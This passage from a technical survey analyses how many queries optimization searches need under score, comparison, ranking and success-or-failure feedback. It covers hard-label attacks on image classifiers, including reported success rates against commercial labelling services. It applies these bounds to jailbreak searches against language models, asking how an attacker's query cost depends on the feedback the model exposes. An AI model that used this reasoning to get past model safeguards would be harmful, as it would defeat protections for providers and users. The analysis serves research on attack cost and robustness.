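which is the lower bound on the error, apart from constants. The proof for noisy scores is almost the same, with $g^2/\sigma^2$ as the information in one score.

When $\kappa = 1$, a comparison can reveal a fixed amount of information no matter how small the gap is. Locating the minimum on a grid with $\ell$ points along each side takes $d\log_2 \ell$ bits, so halving the grid spacing takes only about $d$ more bits, and the error can fall exponentially with the number of comparisons.

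### Shamir's objection

The box in this proof shrinks as the number of queries grows. For $\kappa = 2$ and noisy scores, $r$ is proportional to $T^{-1/4}$, so a searcher with sixteen times as many queries faces a box half as wide. Shamir (2012), in *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization*, objected that such a small box prevents the searcher from making useful queries far from the minimum.

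A one-variable example shows how much this matters. Suppose the function is either $\frac12 w^2 - 0.01w$ or $\frac12 w^2 + 0.01w$, so the minimum is at 0.01 or −0.01. The two functions differ by only 0.0002 at $w = 0.01$, but by 0.02 at $w = 1$. Because the gap is 100 times larger at $w = 1$, a searcher with noisy scores needs only 1/10,000 as many queries there to tell the functions apart. Jamieson and colleagues' box would have excluded $w = 1$.

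Shamir showed that, on a domain of fixed size, noisy scores can reduce the error in minimizing a strongly convex quadratic function to order $d^2/T$, and that no method can do better. The result requires either that the minimum lies at least a fixed distance inside the domain or that the searcher can query slightly outside it. At each step, the method moves every coordinate up or down by the same amount, choosing each sign with a coin flip, and multiplies the single resulting score by the pattern of signs. For a quadratic, the average of these products, after scaling, is exactly the gradient, even if the moves are large. Large moves help because they produce larger differences in the score, which the noise obscures less.

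This escape doesn't work for strongly convex smooth functions in general. Shamir constructed functions whose minimum depends on a hidden pattern of signs, as the quadratics' did, but which become harder to tell apart as the searcher moves away. In one variable they have the form

$$w^2 - \frac{ew}{1 + (w/e)^2},$$

where $e$ is either a small number or its negative. The two versions differ by at most $e^2$ at every point, so distant queries have no advantage. With noise of variance 1, every method leaves an error of at least

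$$0.004\,\min\left\{1, \frac{d}{\sqrt{T}}\right\}$$

on some function of this kind. An earlier method by Agarwal, Dekel and Xiao achieves the same order, so on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ noisy scores are both enough and necessary for accuracy $\varepsilon$. Shamir's objection therefore changes the answer for quadratics, while for the wider class the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate survives and the dependence on dimension gets worse.

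In 1,000 dimensions, Shamir's bound implies that reaching an error of 0.001 takes at least 16 million noisy scores in the worst case. With exact scores on the same functions, the number needed is of order $d\sqrt{A}$, or about 59,000 ignoring constants. The bound for noisy scores, halved, also applies to comparisons with Gaussian noise, because each comparison can be made from two noisy scores.

### Two scores with the same noise

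Some noise comes from the test conditions. Someone tuning a hearing aid could play the same recorded sentence at two settings, or a different sentence at each. If the sentence is the same, its difficulty affects both results and mostly cancels when the tuner subtracts one from the other.

Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, quantified the gain from scoring two points on the same sample. Here $f(x)$ is the average of $F(x; X)$ over a random sample $X$, such as the sentence, and the searcher observes $F$ at one or more points for each sample. They considered convex functions on a ball of radius 1 with slope at most 1 and noise of variance 1. With one score per sample, reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes at least order $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples. With two, order $d/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough for smooth functions, and no method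 can achieve a lower order. In 1,000 dimensions, pairing the scores therefore reduces the order of the number of samples by a factor of 1,000, though each sample takes two queries.

The gain comes from using the same sample for both scores in a finite difference. Dividing by the step length $h$ multiplies any error in the difference between the scores by $1/h$, so independent errors become very large when $h$ is small. Errors that come from the same sample largely cancel before the division, so the searcher can use a very small step.

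Taking more than two scores per sample reduces the number of samples needed but not the total number of scores. For linear functions, one score per sample works about as well as two, since a searcher can take long steps without distorting the slope estimate.

| Answers with random errors | Functions | Order of queries for accuracy $\varepsilon$, without logarithms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, $\kappa = 1$ | Strongly convex, smooth | $d$ necessary, $d$ enough | Jamieson and colleagues |
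| Comparisons, $\kappa = 2$ | Strongly convex, smooth | $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ necessary, $d^3/\varepsilon^2$ enough | Shamir; Jamieson and colleagues |
| Scores with separate noise | Strongly convex quadratics | $d^2/\varepsilon$ necessary and enough | Shamir |
| Scores with separate noise | Strongly convex, smooth | $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ necessary and enough | Shamir |
| Pairs of scores with shared noise | Convex, limited slope | $d/\varepsilon^2$ necessary and enough | Duchi and colleagues |

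### When near-ties become coin flips

Chen and colleagues, writing in November 2026, asked how many noisy comparisons it takes to estimate the slopes at a single point. In their model, the oracle reports that $f$ is higher at $y$ than at $x$ with probability

$$\frac12 + \Phi(f(y) - f(x)),$$

where $\Phi$ is a smooth function that equals zero for a tie. One example is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers often use when they train language models on human preferences. For small gaps, the oracle's advantage over a coin flip is about $\gamma$ times the gap, where $\gamma$ is the slope of $\Phi$ at zero.

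With smooth noise, the searcher can learn slightly more than the gradient's direction, because steeper slopes produce more lopsided votes. The searcher can learn the comparison gradient, $\gamma\nabla f(x)$, which describes how quickly the votes depart from 50–50 as the second point moves away from $x$. The searcher still can't separate $\gamma$ from $\nabla f$, because doubling $f$ while halving $\gamma$ leaves the probability of every answer unchanged.

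To estimate the comparison gradient, Chen and colleagues compare $x$ with $x + hu_t$ for many random directions $u_t$. They record $c_t = 1$ when the oracle reports a rise and $c_t = -1$ when it reports a fall, and compute

$$\hat g = \frac{d}{2hT}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t u_t.$$

The step length $h$ involves a trade-off. A long step distorts the estimate, because the slope changes along the way, and this error is of order $h$. A short step brings the comparison close to a coin flip, and the variance of the estimate can be as large as $d^2/(4h^2T)$. To keep the total error near a target $\varepsilon_g$, the searcher needs $h$ of order $\varepsilon_g$, and the variance then requires

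$$T \approx \frac{d^2}{h^2\varepsilon_g^2} \approx \frac{d^2}{\varepsilon_g^4}$$

comparisons, leaving out constants. If the function's curvature also changes gradually, the distortion is only of order $h^2$. The searcher can take longer steps, and order $d^2/\varepsilon_g^3$ comparisons are enough.

No comparison method has a better order in either case, even if the searcher knows $\Phi$ exactly. The proof uses functions that are almost linear near $x$, with unknown slopes, and flatten out further away. Nearby points differ little in value because they are close, and distant points differ little because the function has returned to its starting value, so every comparison is nearly a coin flip.

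In 1,000 dimensions with $\varepsilon_g = 0.1$, $d^2/\varepsilon_g^4$ is ten billion, whereas exact comparisons find a direction with order $d\log(1/\varepsilon_g)$ queries. The bisection routine for exact comparisons fails under noise because it compares points that are closer and closer to tied, and each halving of the remaining gap quadruples the votes needed to settle the next comparison.

These figures are for reaching a small gradient, whereas Shamir's $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ is for reaching a value within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. On a strongly convex function, the value at a point with gradient length $\varepsilon_g$ is within order $\varepsilon_g^2$ of the minimum. Replacing $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon_g^2$ in Shamir's formula gives $d^2/\varepsilon_g^4$, so the results are consistent. Chen and colleagues also proved, without assuming convexity, that their estimator can be used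 to find a point where the comparison gradient has length at most $\varepsilon_g$ with order $d^2/\varepsilon_g^6$ comparisons on average.

### Comparisons that hide the average

More queries cannot help in another of Chen and colleagues' examples. The searcher wants to lower the average of two functions of one variable, $z$, but each comparison uses only one of them, chosen at random. There are two possible problems:

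| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | $3z$ | $-z$ | $z$ |
| Problem B | $z$ | $-3z$ | $-z$ |

In both problems, exact comparisons show that function 1 rises with $z$ and function 2 falls. The answers are identical, but the searcher should decrease $z$ in problem A and increase it in problem B. Any rule for choosing the direction is wrong at least half the time in one of the problems.

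Smooth noise makes the problems distinguishable. Suppose that when $z$ increases by one, the oracle reports a rise with probability 50% plus five percentage points per unit of gap. In problem A, it reports a rise 65% of the time for function 1 and 45% of the time for function 2, or 55% overall. In problem B, the figures are 55% and 35%, or 45% overall. The error rates depend on the size of each gap, which exact answers don't show. This works only if the noise has the same strength $\gamma$ for both functions.

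The example may be relevant to universal jailbreaks, although this is an inference, since Chen and colleagues write about optimization in general. An attacker who wants one prompt addition to work on many forbidden requests may try to raise its average score across them. Suppose each comparison tests two versions of the addition on a single request and shows only which did better. The attacker then can't distinguish a new version that helps a lot on one request and hurts slightly on another from one that helps slightly on the first and hurts a lot on the second. An attacker with scores could average them and see the difference. An attacker with only comparisons could ask which version did better on the whole set of requests, but gathering those results would take more queries.

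The difficulty disappears if the attacker cares only about how many requests succeed and every attempt has a fixed outcome. A version then gains or loses exactly one success on each request where the outcome changes, so all the gaps have the same size and the attacker only needs to count them.

### What a ranking adds

A ranking of ten candidates determines all 45 pairwise comparisons. It carries at most $\log_2 10! \approx 21.8$ bits of information, not 45, because many of the comparisons follow from others, since if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

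Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, studied an oracle that receives $m$ candidates and returns the best $k$ of them in order. Such an answer settles $km - (k^2 + k)/2$ comparisons. For ten candidates, the numbers are:

| What the oracle returns | Comparisons settled | Most information possible |
|---|---|---|
| The best one | 9 | 3.3 bits |
| The best three, in order | 24 | 9.5 bits |
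| All ten, in order | 45 | 21.8 bits |

The search method draws $m$ random points around the current one and asks for a ranking. For every pair whose order is known, it takes the vector from the better point to the worse one. It then averages these vectors and moves in the opposite direction. A single comparison would give the same direction on average, but with more random variation.

Comparisons that share a candidate are not independent, so the improvement is smaller than the same number of independent comparisons would give. Tang and colleagues' bound on the variation has one term that shrinks in proportion to the number of comparisons and a second that accounts for shared candidates. When the oracle ranks ten candidates in full, the second term can be up to 16 times the first. If the oracle names only the best candidate, adding candidates does not shrink the bound on the second term.

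If the rankings are exact, the method finds a point whose gradient has length of order $\sqrt{d/T}$ after $T$ rounds for smooth functions, convex or not. Rankings can also help the searcher choose how far to move. The searcher asks which is best among the current point and the points reached by steps of several lengths in the chosen direction. If the current point is best, none of the steps was an improvement.

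Ye (2025), in *Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities of Rank-Based Zeroth-order Algorithm*, went further, with a December 2025 proof that rankings match scores even when the function is an average over random samples. In each round, Ye's method ranks $N$ random points on one sample. It averages the directions of the best quarter, subtracts the average of the worst quarter, and moves that way. The stated number of queries is of order

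$$\frac{dLG^2}{\tau^2\varepsilon}$$

for strongly convex functions, where $L$ is the smoothness constant and $G^2$ limits the average squared length of a sample's gradient. Without convexity, it is of order $dLG^2/\varepsilon^2$, with $\varepsilon$ now the target for the average squared gradient length. Both match the best known rates for score-based methods. The theorems assume that:

- every sample function is smooth
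- no sample's gradient ever shrinks below some fixed positive length, even at the minimum of the average
- each ranking is exact and uses the same sample for all $N$ points.

The theorems also rely on the length of the current sample's gradient, which rankings do not provide, and make the length of each step proportional to it. Tripling a sample function triples the gradient's length but leaves every ranking unchanged. The same ambiguity arises in Chen and colleagues' problems A and B.

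One step of the proof is also wrong as written. It assumes that the top quarter of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution will almost certainly exceed 2, but only about 2% of such draws do. Lowering the threshold to 0.5, which about 31% of draws exceed, seems to fix the step but makes the constants larger. Even with that fix, the proof that rankings match scores holds only if the searcher also knows how steep each sample is, or if all the samples are about equally steep.

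## Proofs for search over strings and for success-or-failure answers

A prompt is a string of tokens, so an attacker can't change it by an arbitrarily small amount and measure the slope, as most of the methods so far require. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible 20-token additions to a prompt. Researchers who study evolutionary algorithms have worked out how many queries a search over strings takes, mostly for strings of $n$ bits, where $n$ plays the role of the dimension $d$. For the hardest function in a class, they count the queries until the searcher first tries the best string, averaged over any random choices it makes.

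For smooth convex functions, replacing scores with comparisons multiplied the number of queries by only a logarithmic factor, up to constants. For strings, the same change can leave the number of queries unaffected or increase it enormously.

### Two games with a hidden string

*Ranking-Based Black-Box Complexity* (Doerr and Winzen, 2011) compares exact scores with rankings on two standard test problems. In both, the searcher must find a hidden string of $n$ bits, and the score of a guess depends on which of its bits match the hidden string.

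- In OneMax, the score is the number of positions that agree. This is the board game Mastermind with two colours.
- In BinaryValue, the positions have weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the score is the total weight of the positions that agree.

Suppose the hidden string is 1011 and the searcher knows that the weights, from left to right, are 8, 4, 2 and 1. The searcher guesses 0010. The second and third positions agree, so the BinaryValue score is 4 + 2 = 6. No other set of these weights adds up to 6, so the searcher knows that exactly those two positions are right and flips the other two to get 1011. The OneMax score of the same guess is 2, which leaves six possible strings.

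A ranking reveals much less about BinaryValue. If the searcher also tries 1100, which scores 8, a ranking shows only that 1100 beats 0010. The two guesses differ in the first three positions, but the first outweighs the other two together, so it alone decides the result. The searcher learns that the hidden string starts with 1, which leaves eight possible strings.

One BinaryValue score thus answers $n$ yes-or-no questions. When the searcher knows the weights, the search takes slightly under two queries on average, however long the string is (Doerr 2018, *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*). In a harder version, the searcher doesn't know which position has which weight, so the first score shows which weights are right but not which positions they belong to. The searcher can match weights to positions by flipping half of the positions and seeing which weights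 change, then repeating this with different halves. Doerr and Winzen proved that $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 2$ queries are enough, or 12 for a string of 1,000 bits.

With rankings alone, the same problem takes more than $n - 1 = 999$ queries. Doerr and Winzen proved this by showing that $t$ ranked strings reveal at most $t - 1$ bits of the hidden string. We can divide the strings into two groups by their bit at the heaviest position, then divide each group by the next heaviest, and so on. Separating $t$ strings takes $t - 1$ divisions, and each division reveals at most the one hidden bit at its position. A ranking of ten candidates can carry up to 21.8 bits in general, but here it reveals at most 9. Flipping one position at a time and keeping the better string takes $n + 1$ queries, which is close to the lower bound.

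### Why rankings are enough for OneMax

A OneMax score is a whole number from 0 to $n$, so it carries at most $\log_2(n+1)$ bits. The searcher needs $n$ bits to identify the hidden string, so it must make at least order $n/\log n$ queries. For a 1,000-bit string, this lower bound is about 100 queries. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed in 1963 that order $n/\log n$ queries are also enough. Their searcher tries random strings, and after order $n/\log n$ of them, only one hidden string is likely to fit all the scores. Later work reduced the number to about $2n/\log_2 n$, or about 200 for 1,000 bits if lower-order terms are ignored. The searcher can choose all the random strings in advance and needs the scores only to work out the last query.

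Doerr and Winzen proved that a searcher who sees rankings instead of scores also needs only order $n/\log n$ queries, because the searcher can convert the ranks back into scores. Nearly all random strings score close to $n/2$, so a large enough sample includes every score in that middle range. A ranking that shows ties therefore sorts the strings into consecutive score levels. To find the level for $n/2$, the searcher takes a string and its opposite, in which every bit is flipped. Their scores add up to $n$, so the level halfway between them is $n/2$, and the searcher counts up and down from there to get the other scores.

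This works only if the searcher can rank each new string against all the earlier ones. Doerr and Lengler (2015), in *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions*, studied a searcher who keeps one earlier string and learns only whether a new one is better, equal or worse. Each answer then gives at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, so OneMax takes order $n$ queries. The table gives the results for 1,000 bits.

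| Feedback | OneMax | BinaryValue, unknown weights |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | At least 100; about 200 enough | 12 enough |
| Ranking of all strings so far | Order $n/\log n$ | More than 999; 1,001 enough |
| Better, equal or worse than one earlier string | At least 630; 1,001 enough | More than 999; 1,001 enough |

Exact scores are less informative in a third test problem, LeadingOnes, where the score is the number of correct positions before the first mistake. The searcher learns nothing about later positions until all the earlier ones are right, so it needs about $n/2$ queries on average when the order of the positions is known.

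Doerr also describes Jump functions, which are OneMax with the score hidden near the target. If the searcher sees a score of zero for every string with between 1 and $\ell$ mistakes, a basic evolutionary algorithm has to correct the last $\ell + 1$ positions by chance in a single step. This takes on the order of $n^{\ell+1}$ queries, or a million for 1,000 bits and $\ell = 1$. A better algorithm may need far fewer.

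### When failures give no clue

Outcome-only feedback is the extreme case, in which every string except the target scores zero. Doerr's survey calls this problem Needle. Each failure rules out one string and gives no information about the others, so the best method is to try strings in random order without repeats. With $N$ strings, this takes $(N+1)/2$ queries on average.

An attacker usually has more than one prompt that would work. Suppose that each new candidate succeeds with probability $p$, the success density, regardless of which candidates have already failed. Let $E$ be the average number of queries needed. The attacker always makes the first query, and with probability $1 - p$ it fails and leaves the attacker exactly where they started. So

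$$E = 1 + (1-p)E, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad E = \frac{1}{p}.$$

If one candidate in a million succeeds, the attacker needs a million queries on average. Choosing candidates more cleverly can't help, because by assumption they all have the same chance of success. The attacker has an even chance of succeeding within about 693,000 queries, but needs 4.6 million for a 99% chance.

Avoiding repeats helps much only when there are very few successes. With one success among a million candidates, a random search without repeats takes about 500,000 queries on average. With ten successes among ten million, it takes about 909,000. Allowing repeats raises the average to a million in both cases. If a model draws its replies at random, even repeating a prompt is a new attempt.

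The most important assumption here is that failures give no clue about which prompts will succeed. If successful prompts resemble each other, or if some refusals come closer to an answer than others, an attacker who can detect this may need far fewer than $1/p$ queries.

### The minimum for one-bit answers

How much better can an attacker do if each query still returns only one bit? By the counting argument from the guessing game, $q$ one-bit answers can lead to at most $2^q$ different final guesses. If the attacker starts with no idea which candidates succeed, each of those guesses is right with probability $p$. The chance that the method ends in a success is therefore at most $2^q p$. To be certain of success, the attacker needs $2^q p \ge 1$, or

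$$q \ge \log_2 \frac{1}{p}.$$

For one success in a million, this is 20 queries. Making random choices doesn't lower the limit, because a random method is a mixture of fixed methods and the limit applies to each of them. Doerr's survey gives a similar bound for the average number of queries. If any of $N$ strings could be the target and each answer has $k$ possible values, the average is at least $\lceil \log_k N \rceil - 1$. For a million strings and one-bit answers, that is 19.

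An attacker needs questions that split the remaining possibilities in half to reach the minimum number of queries. An attacker who sees only whether each attempt succeeded can't ask such questions, because each query tests a single candidate.

### Why a comparison can be worth more than an outcome

The average information in a success-or-failure answer is

$$p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

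bits, which shrinks quickly as successes become rarer.

| Success density $p$ | Information in one outcome | Average queries if failures give no clue | Minimum for any one-bit answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 10 | 4 |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 100 | 7 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 1,000 | 10 |
| One in a million | 0.00002 bits | 1,000,000 | 20 |

A reliable comparison can give the attacker a full bit of information, about 47,000 times as much as the outcome in the last row. But that bit only identifies which candidate scores higher, which may not bring the attacker closer to a success. Finding the best of a million unrelated candidates takes 999,999 comparisons, about as many queries as testing them all, because each comparison eliminates only one candidate. Comparisons are even less useful in Needle, where any two failures are tied.

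Comparisons save queries when the result also applies to candidates that the searcher hasn't tried. In OneMax, a comparison showing that the seventh bit should be 1 rules out half of all strings, so about 1,000 comparisons are enough to find one string among $2^{1000}$.

Comparisons can also make outcomes more informative. *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries* (2020) describes a method for labelling a list of items as positive or negative. It first sorts the items with order $n\log n$ comparisons, then uses bisection to find where the labels change, which takes order $\log n$ labels. For a million items, sorting takes at least about 18.5 million comparisons, after which 20 labels are enough.

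*The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) proved a related result for classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary. A learner who receives labels for random points gains little from either choosing the points or adding comparisons, but a learner who does both needs exponentially fewer queries. One difficulty with labels alone is that the boundary may cut off only a thin slice of the space, and every label is the same until a query lands in that slice.

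### Reading outcomes at the decision boundary

Researchers who attack image classifiers try to make them mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. For years, they have had to do this in the hard-label setting, where the attacker sees only the classifier's top label. Each query therefore shows whether the altered picture fooled the classifier.

In this task, unlike in most jailbreak searches, the attacker can easily find a first success, such as a picture of something else or the original with enough random noise added. The difficulty is finding a success that looks almost the same as the original.

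Let $S(x)$ be a hidden score that is positive when picture $x$ fools the classifier and negative when it doesn't. In a hard-label attack, the attacker sees only the sign of $S(x)$. The decision boundary is where $S(x) = 0$. Far from it, small changes to the picture almost never change the sign, so the attacker learns nothing about which direction to move. The attack therefore has to keep its search in the narrow region near the boundary, as *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains.

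Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, made use of this in a loop of three steps:

1. Bisect the line between the original picture, which fails, and a known success, to find a picture $x$ almost exactly on the boundary.
2. Add a small random change $\delta u$ to $x$ and look at the outcome. Because $S(x)$ is practically zero, $x + \delta u$ succeeds exactly when $S(x + \delta u) > S(x)$. The outcome is therefore a comparison between the two pictures, and it takes only one query.
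3. Average many random directions, counting each as positive if it succeeded and negative if it failed. This gives an estimate of the uphill direction of $S$. Step that way, further into the region of successes, and bisect back towards the original.

About half of the random changes in the second step succeed, so each outcome gives nearly one bit of information. The estimate in the third step has the same form as the one for noisy comparisons in the previous section.

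The method depends on finding the boundary very precisely. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright proved that the average of the estimate points in nearly the right direction if $\delta$ is small compared with $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of colour values in the picture. The distance from $x$ to the boundary has to be smaller still, because in high dimensions a random change moves almost entirely along the boundary rather than across it. A standard picture from the ImageNet collection has 224 × 224 pixels and three colours, so $d = 150{,}528$. If $x$ is inside the success region by just 1% of $\delta$, their formula implies that fewer than 3 in 10,000 random changes fail, so the outcomes again give almost no information. Their setting requires an accuracy of $d^{-3/2}$, which bisection reaches in only about 26 queries.

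The Boundary Attack, an earlier method from 2017, also made small random changes near the boundary, but it discarded the ones that failed, while HopSkipJump uses the results of both failures and successes. On small photographs from CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump fooled the classifier about 70% of the time after 1,000 queries, with no colour value changed by more than 8 steps out of 255. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do as well.

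*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) turned outcomes into comparisons in a different way. The attacker wants the direction away from the original picture in which the boundary is closest. An earlier method measured the distance in each direction by bisection, using tens of queries per distance and about 20,000 per picture. Sign-OPT instead tests a single point in the new direction, at the distance where the boundary lies in the old one. If the attack succeeds there, the boundary is closer in the new direction. One query is therefore enough to compare two distances, and the attack needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries than the earlier method.

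Cheng and colleagues also proved that the method converges, but their guarantee is weak for pictures of ordinary size. With $Q$ comparisons per step, it allows an error of order $d/\sqrt{Q}$, which is small only if $Q$ is larger than $d^2$. For an ImageNet picture, $d^2$ is over 20 billion, while attackers typically use 200 comparisons per step.

### Hard-label attacks in 2026

Newer attacks look only for the signs of the gradient, which show whether to raise or lower each colour value, rather than its exact direction. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of this approach. It first considers an attacker who tries random patterns of signs to find one whose alignment with the gradient is at least $\zeta$, where 1 is perfect alignment and 0 is none. The paper's upper bound on the number of patterns needed grows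 like $e^{Cd\zeta^2}$, where $d$ is the number of colour values and $C$ is at least 1. For a CIFAR-10 picture, with $d = 3{,}072$, an even chance of reaching an alignment of 0.1 takes up to 15 trillion patterns if $C = 1$. The true number may be far lower, but Hoeffding's inequality shows that it is at least 2.3 million.

A structured search does much better. The attacker flips the signs of a whole block of pixels, keeps the change if it brings the boundary closer, and moves on to smaller blocks. Liu and colleagues proved that RayS, an attack of this kind, eventually aligns with the gradient's signs if it chooses good blocks at each stage.

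Their own attack, DPAttack, adds two improvements. It takes its first pattern of signs from the frequencies in the original picture, which requires no queries, and then treats each run of equal signs as one unit. This reduces an ImageNet picture from about 150,000 values to between 6,000 and 20,000 units. They proved that DPAttack takes fewer queries than repeatedly halving the picture if the first pattern is positively correlated with the true signs and its runs match the gradient's blocks well enough.

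The tests used 200 ImageNet pictures and a standard classifier, ResNet-50. An attack succeeded if it caused any wrong label, and it could not change any colour value by more than 5% of the full range.

| Attack | Success within 50 queries | Success within 1,000 queries | Median queries in successful attacks, 1,000 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 20.5% | 150 |
| RayS, with blocks | 16.5% | 89.5% | 226 |
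| ADBA, a faster version of RayS | 22.5% | 93.5% | 97 |
| DPAttack, fixed block size | 51.5% | 95.5% | 44 |
| DPAttack, block size chosen for each picture | 55.0% | 97.5% | 36 |

The 21.0% success rate that Liu and colleagues report for HopSkipJump with 5,000 queries is probably too low. In the original HopSkipJump experiments, also on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, half of the pictures needed a change of no more than 1.7% after 5,000 queries, so more than half would have met the 5% limit. The lead over RayS and ADBA is more convincing because those attacks performed well in the same test.

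Much of DPAttack's advantage comes from its first guess. The version with a fixed block size fooled the classifier on 37% of the pictures within 10 queries, which leaves little time to learn from outcomes. In a separate test on another kind of classifier, with 500 queries allowed, Liu and colleagues changed the starting pattern and the search method separately:

| | ADBA's search | DPAttack's search |
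|---|---|---|
| Start from random noise | 52.5% | 70.5% |
| Start from the picture's frequencies | 75.5% | 85.5% |

The better start alone raised the success rate by 23 percentage points, and the better search alone raised it by 18. A better start raises the success density $p$, while a better search extracts more information from each outcome.

The attack also worked on commercial image-labelling services from Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga. With the same 5% limit, the version that chooses its block size succeeded on 75% to 100% of the pictures, with medians of 21 to 23 queries.

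Forcing a particular wrong label is harder than causing any mistake. On ImageNet, the median overall change that HopSkipJump needed was about seven times as large for a chosen label as for any wrong label after 1,000 queries, and 13 times as large after 20,000. A jailbreak is closer to the targeted attack, since the attacker wants a specific answer. But even a targeted image attacker starts with a success. *GuidedRay* (2026), for example, assumes that the attacker has at least one picture that the classifier already gives the chosen label. An attacker looking for a first jailbreak has no such example, and so has no second point from which to bisect.

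## What the proofs predict for prompts

If a search for a jailbreak behaves like the searches in the theorems, three predictions follow:

1. Replacing log-probabilities with reliable comparisons should multiply the number of queries by only a logarithmic factor.
2. If comparisons become less reliable near ties, the number should grow as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy the attacker needs.
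3. If the attacker sees only successes and refusals, the search should take about $1/p$ queries, unless some refusals show partial progress.

### Predictions by type of service

The table below uses rates for smooth, strongly convex functions. *High-Probability Guarantees for Random Zeroth-Order Gradient Descent* (Ye, 2026) proves that order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ queries are enough with exact scores. Raising the chance of success from 99% to 99.9% adds about 18 steps of two queries each, whatever the dimension. If comparisons are right with probability at least $\frac12 + \delta_0$ on every pair, the rate is order $(d/\delta_0^2)\log(1/\varepsilon)$. This is a 2021 result listed in *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (El Bakkali El Kadi, Bouftini and colleagues, 2026).

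| What the attacker can read | Predicted order of queries | Result that would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Exact log-probabilities | $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | Comparisons of the same score take far fewer queries |
| The target's choice between two prompts, equally reliable for every pair | $(d/\delta_0^2)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | Hundreds of times as many queries as with log-probabilities, although nearly every choice is right |
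| The target's choice between two prompts, less reliable near ties | At least $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | Halving $\varepsilon$ barely changes the number |
| A judge model's scores for randomly sampled replies | Up to $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | Halving $\varepsilon$ barely changes the number |
| Only an answer or a refusal | $1/p$ | The average is far below $1/p$ |

The exponent in the fourth row depends on how smooth the score is. *Minimax Oracle Call Complexity, Rounds and Admissible Noise in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) gives a query count of order $d^2\varepsilon^{-\beta/(\beta-1)}$, where a larger $\beta$ means a smoother score. As $\beta$ grows, the power of $1/\varepsilon$ falls from 2 towards 1, but the factor $d^2$ remains.

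A fair test of the first prediction changes the feedback but keeps the target, requests, starting prompts and way of writing candidates the same. The result also depends on the search method. Many attackers change a prompt at random and keep the change if the score improves. This method uses only the order of the scores, so it would try the same prompts in the same number of queries if it received exact comparisons instead. Equal query counts in such an experiment would not be evidence about methods that also use the size of each improvement.

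To test the third prediction, an experimenter can estimate $p$ by drawing many candidates as the attacker would and counting the successes. Each request needs its own estimate. If $p$ is 10% for half the requests and 0.1% for the rest, the average $p$ is about 5%, which suggests an average of about 20 queries. The true average is 505, because the easy requests take 10 queries on average and the hard ones take 1,000.

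A written refusal may also carry more than one bit. *Feedback Descent* (2025), a paper on improving text with written feedback, shows that in the extreme case, where every explanation conveys the full gradient, the number of queries does not depend on $d$. If each explanation revealed only a single slope chosen at random, the number would again grow in proportion to $d$.

### A 20-token addition

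Suppose an attacker adds 20 tokens to a request, choosing from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about $10^{94}$ possible additions, and specifying one of them takes

$$20\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 312 \text{ bits}.$$

If only one addition worked, the attacker would need at least 312 yes-or-no answers to be sure of finding it. But if one addition in a million works, there are about $10^{88}$ working additions, and the attacker can use any of them. The attacker then needs only $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 20$ bits. The other 292 bits specify which working addition it is, which the attacker doesn't need to know.

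Collecting 20 bits takes at least 20 queries at one bit per query. With outcomes alone, an attack takes a million queries on average when failures give no clue. Nearly all of this difference comes from how little information each outcome carries, since collecting 20 bits at 0.0000214 bits per query takes about 930,000 queries.

The number of comparisons needed could fall anywhere between these figures. If each position contributes separately to the score, and one token's performance at a position reveals nothing about the other tokens, finding the best token for one position takes 49,999 comparisons. Finding all 20 takes 999,980, which is no better than guessing. An attacker could stop earlier, at the first addition that works, but would need far fewer comparisons only if tokens resembled one another, so that one comparison also ruled out tokens the attacker hadn't tried.

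*Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (2025) proves a general theorem for discrete problems, but its bound is too large to help much here. It shows that about $n^2$ comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to optimize a sum of separate contributions from $n$ on-off switches, whichever combinations of switches are allowed. With one switch for each possible token at each position in the prompt, $n$ is a million and the bound is about a trillion comparisons.

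### Discrete prompts and uneven scores

Most of the theorems assume that inputs are continuous and scores are convex, but prompts are discrete and their scores need not be convex. This affects the third prediction least, because its derivation uses neither assumption.

The first prediction is much less certain. In the BinaryValue game, 12 exact scores were enough to find a string of 1,000 bits, while rankings took more than 999 queries. If a log-probability combined many separate contributions in a way the attacker could decode, replacing it with comparisons could increase the number of queries just as much. Nobody has shown that log-probabilities work like this, but the proofs for smooth convex functions don't rule it out.

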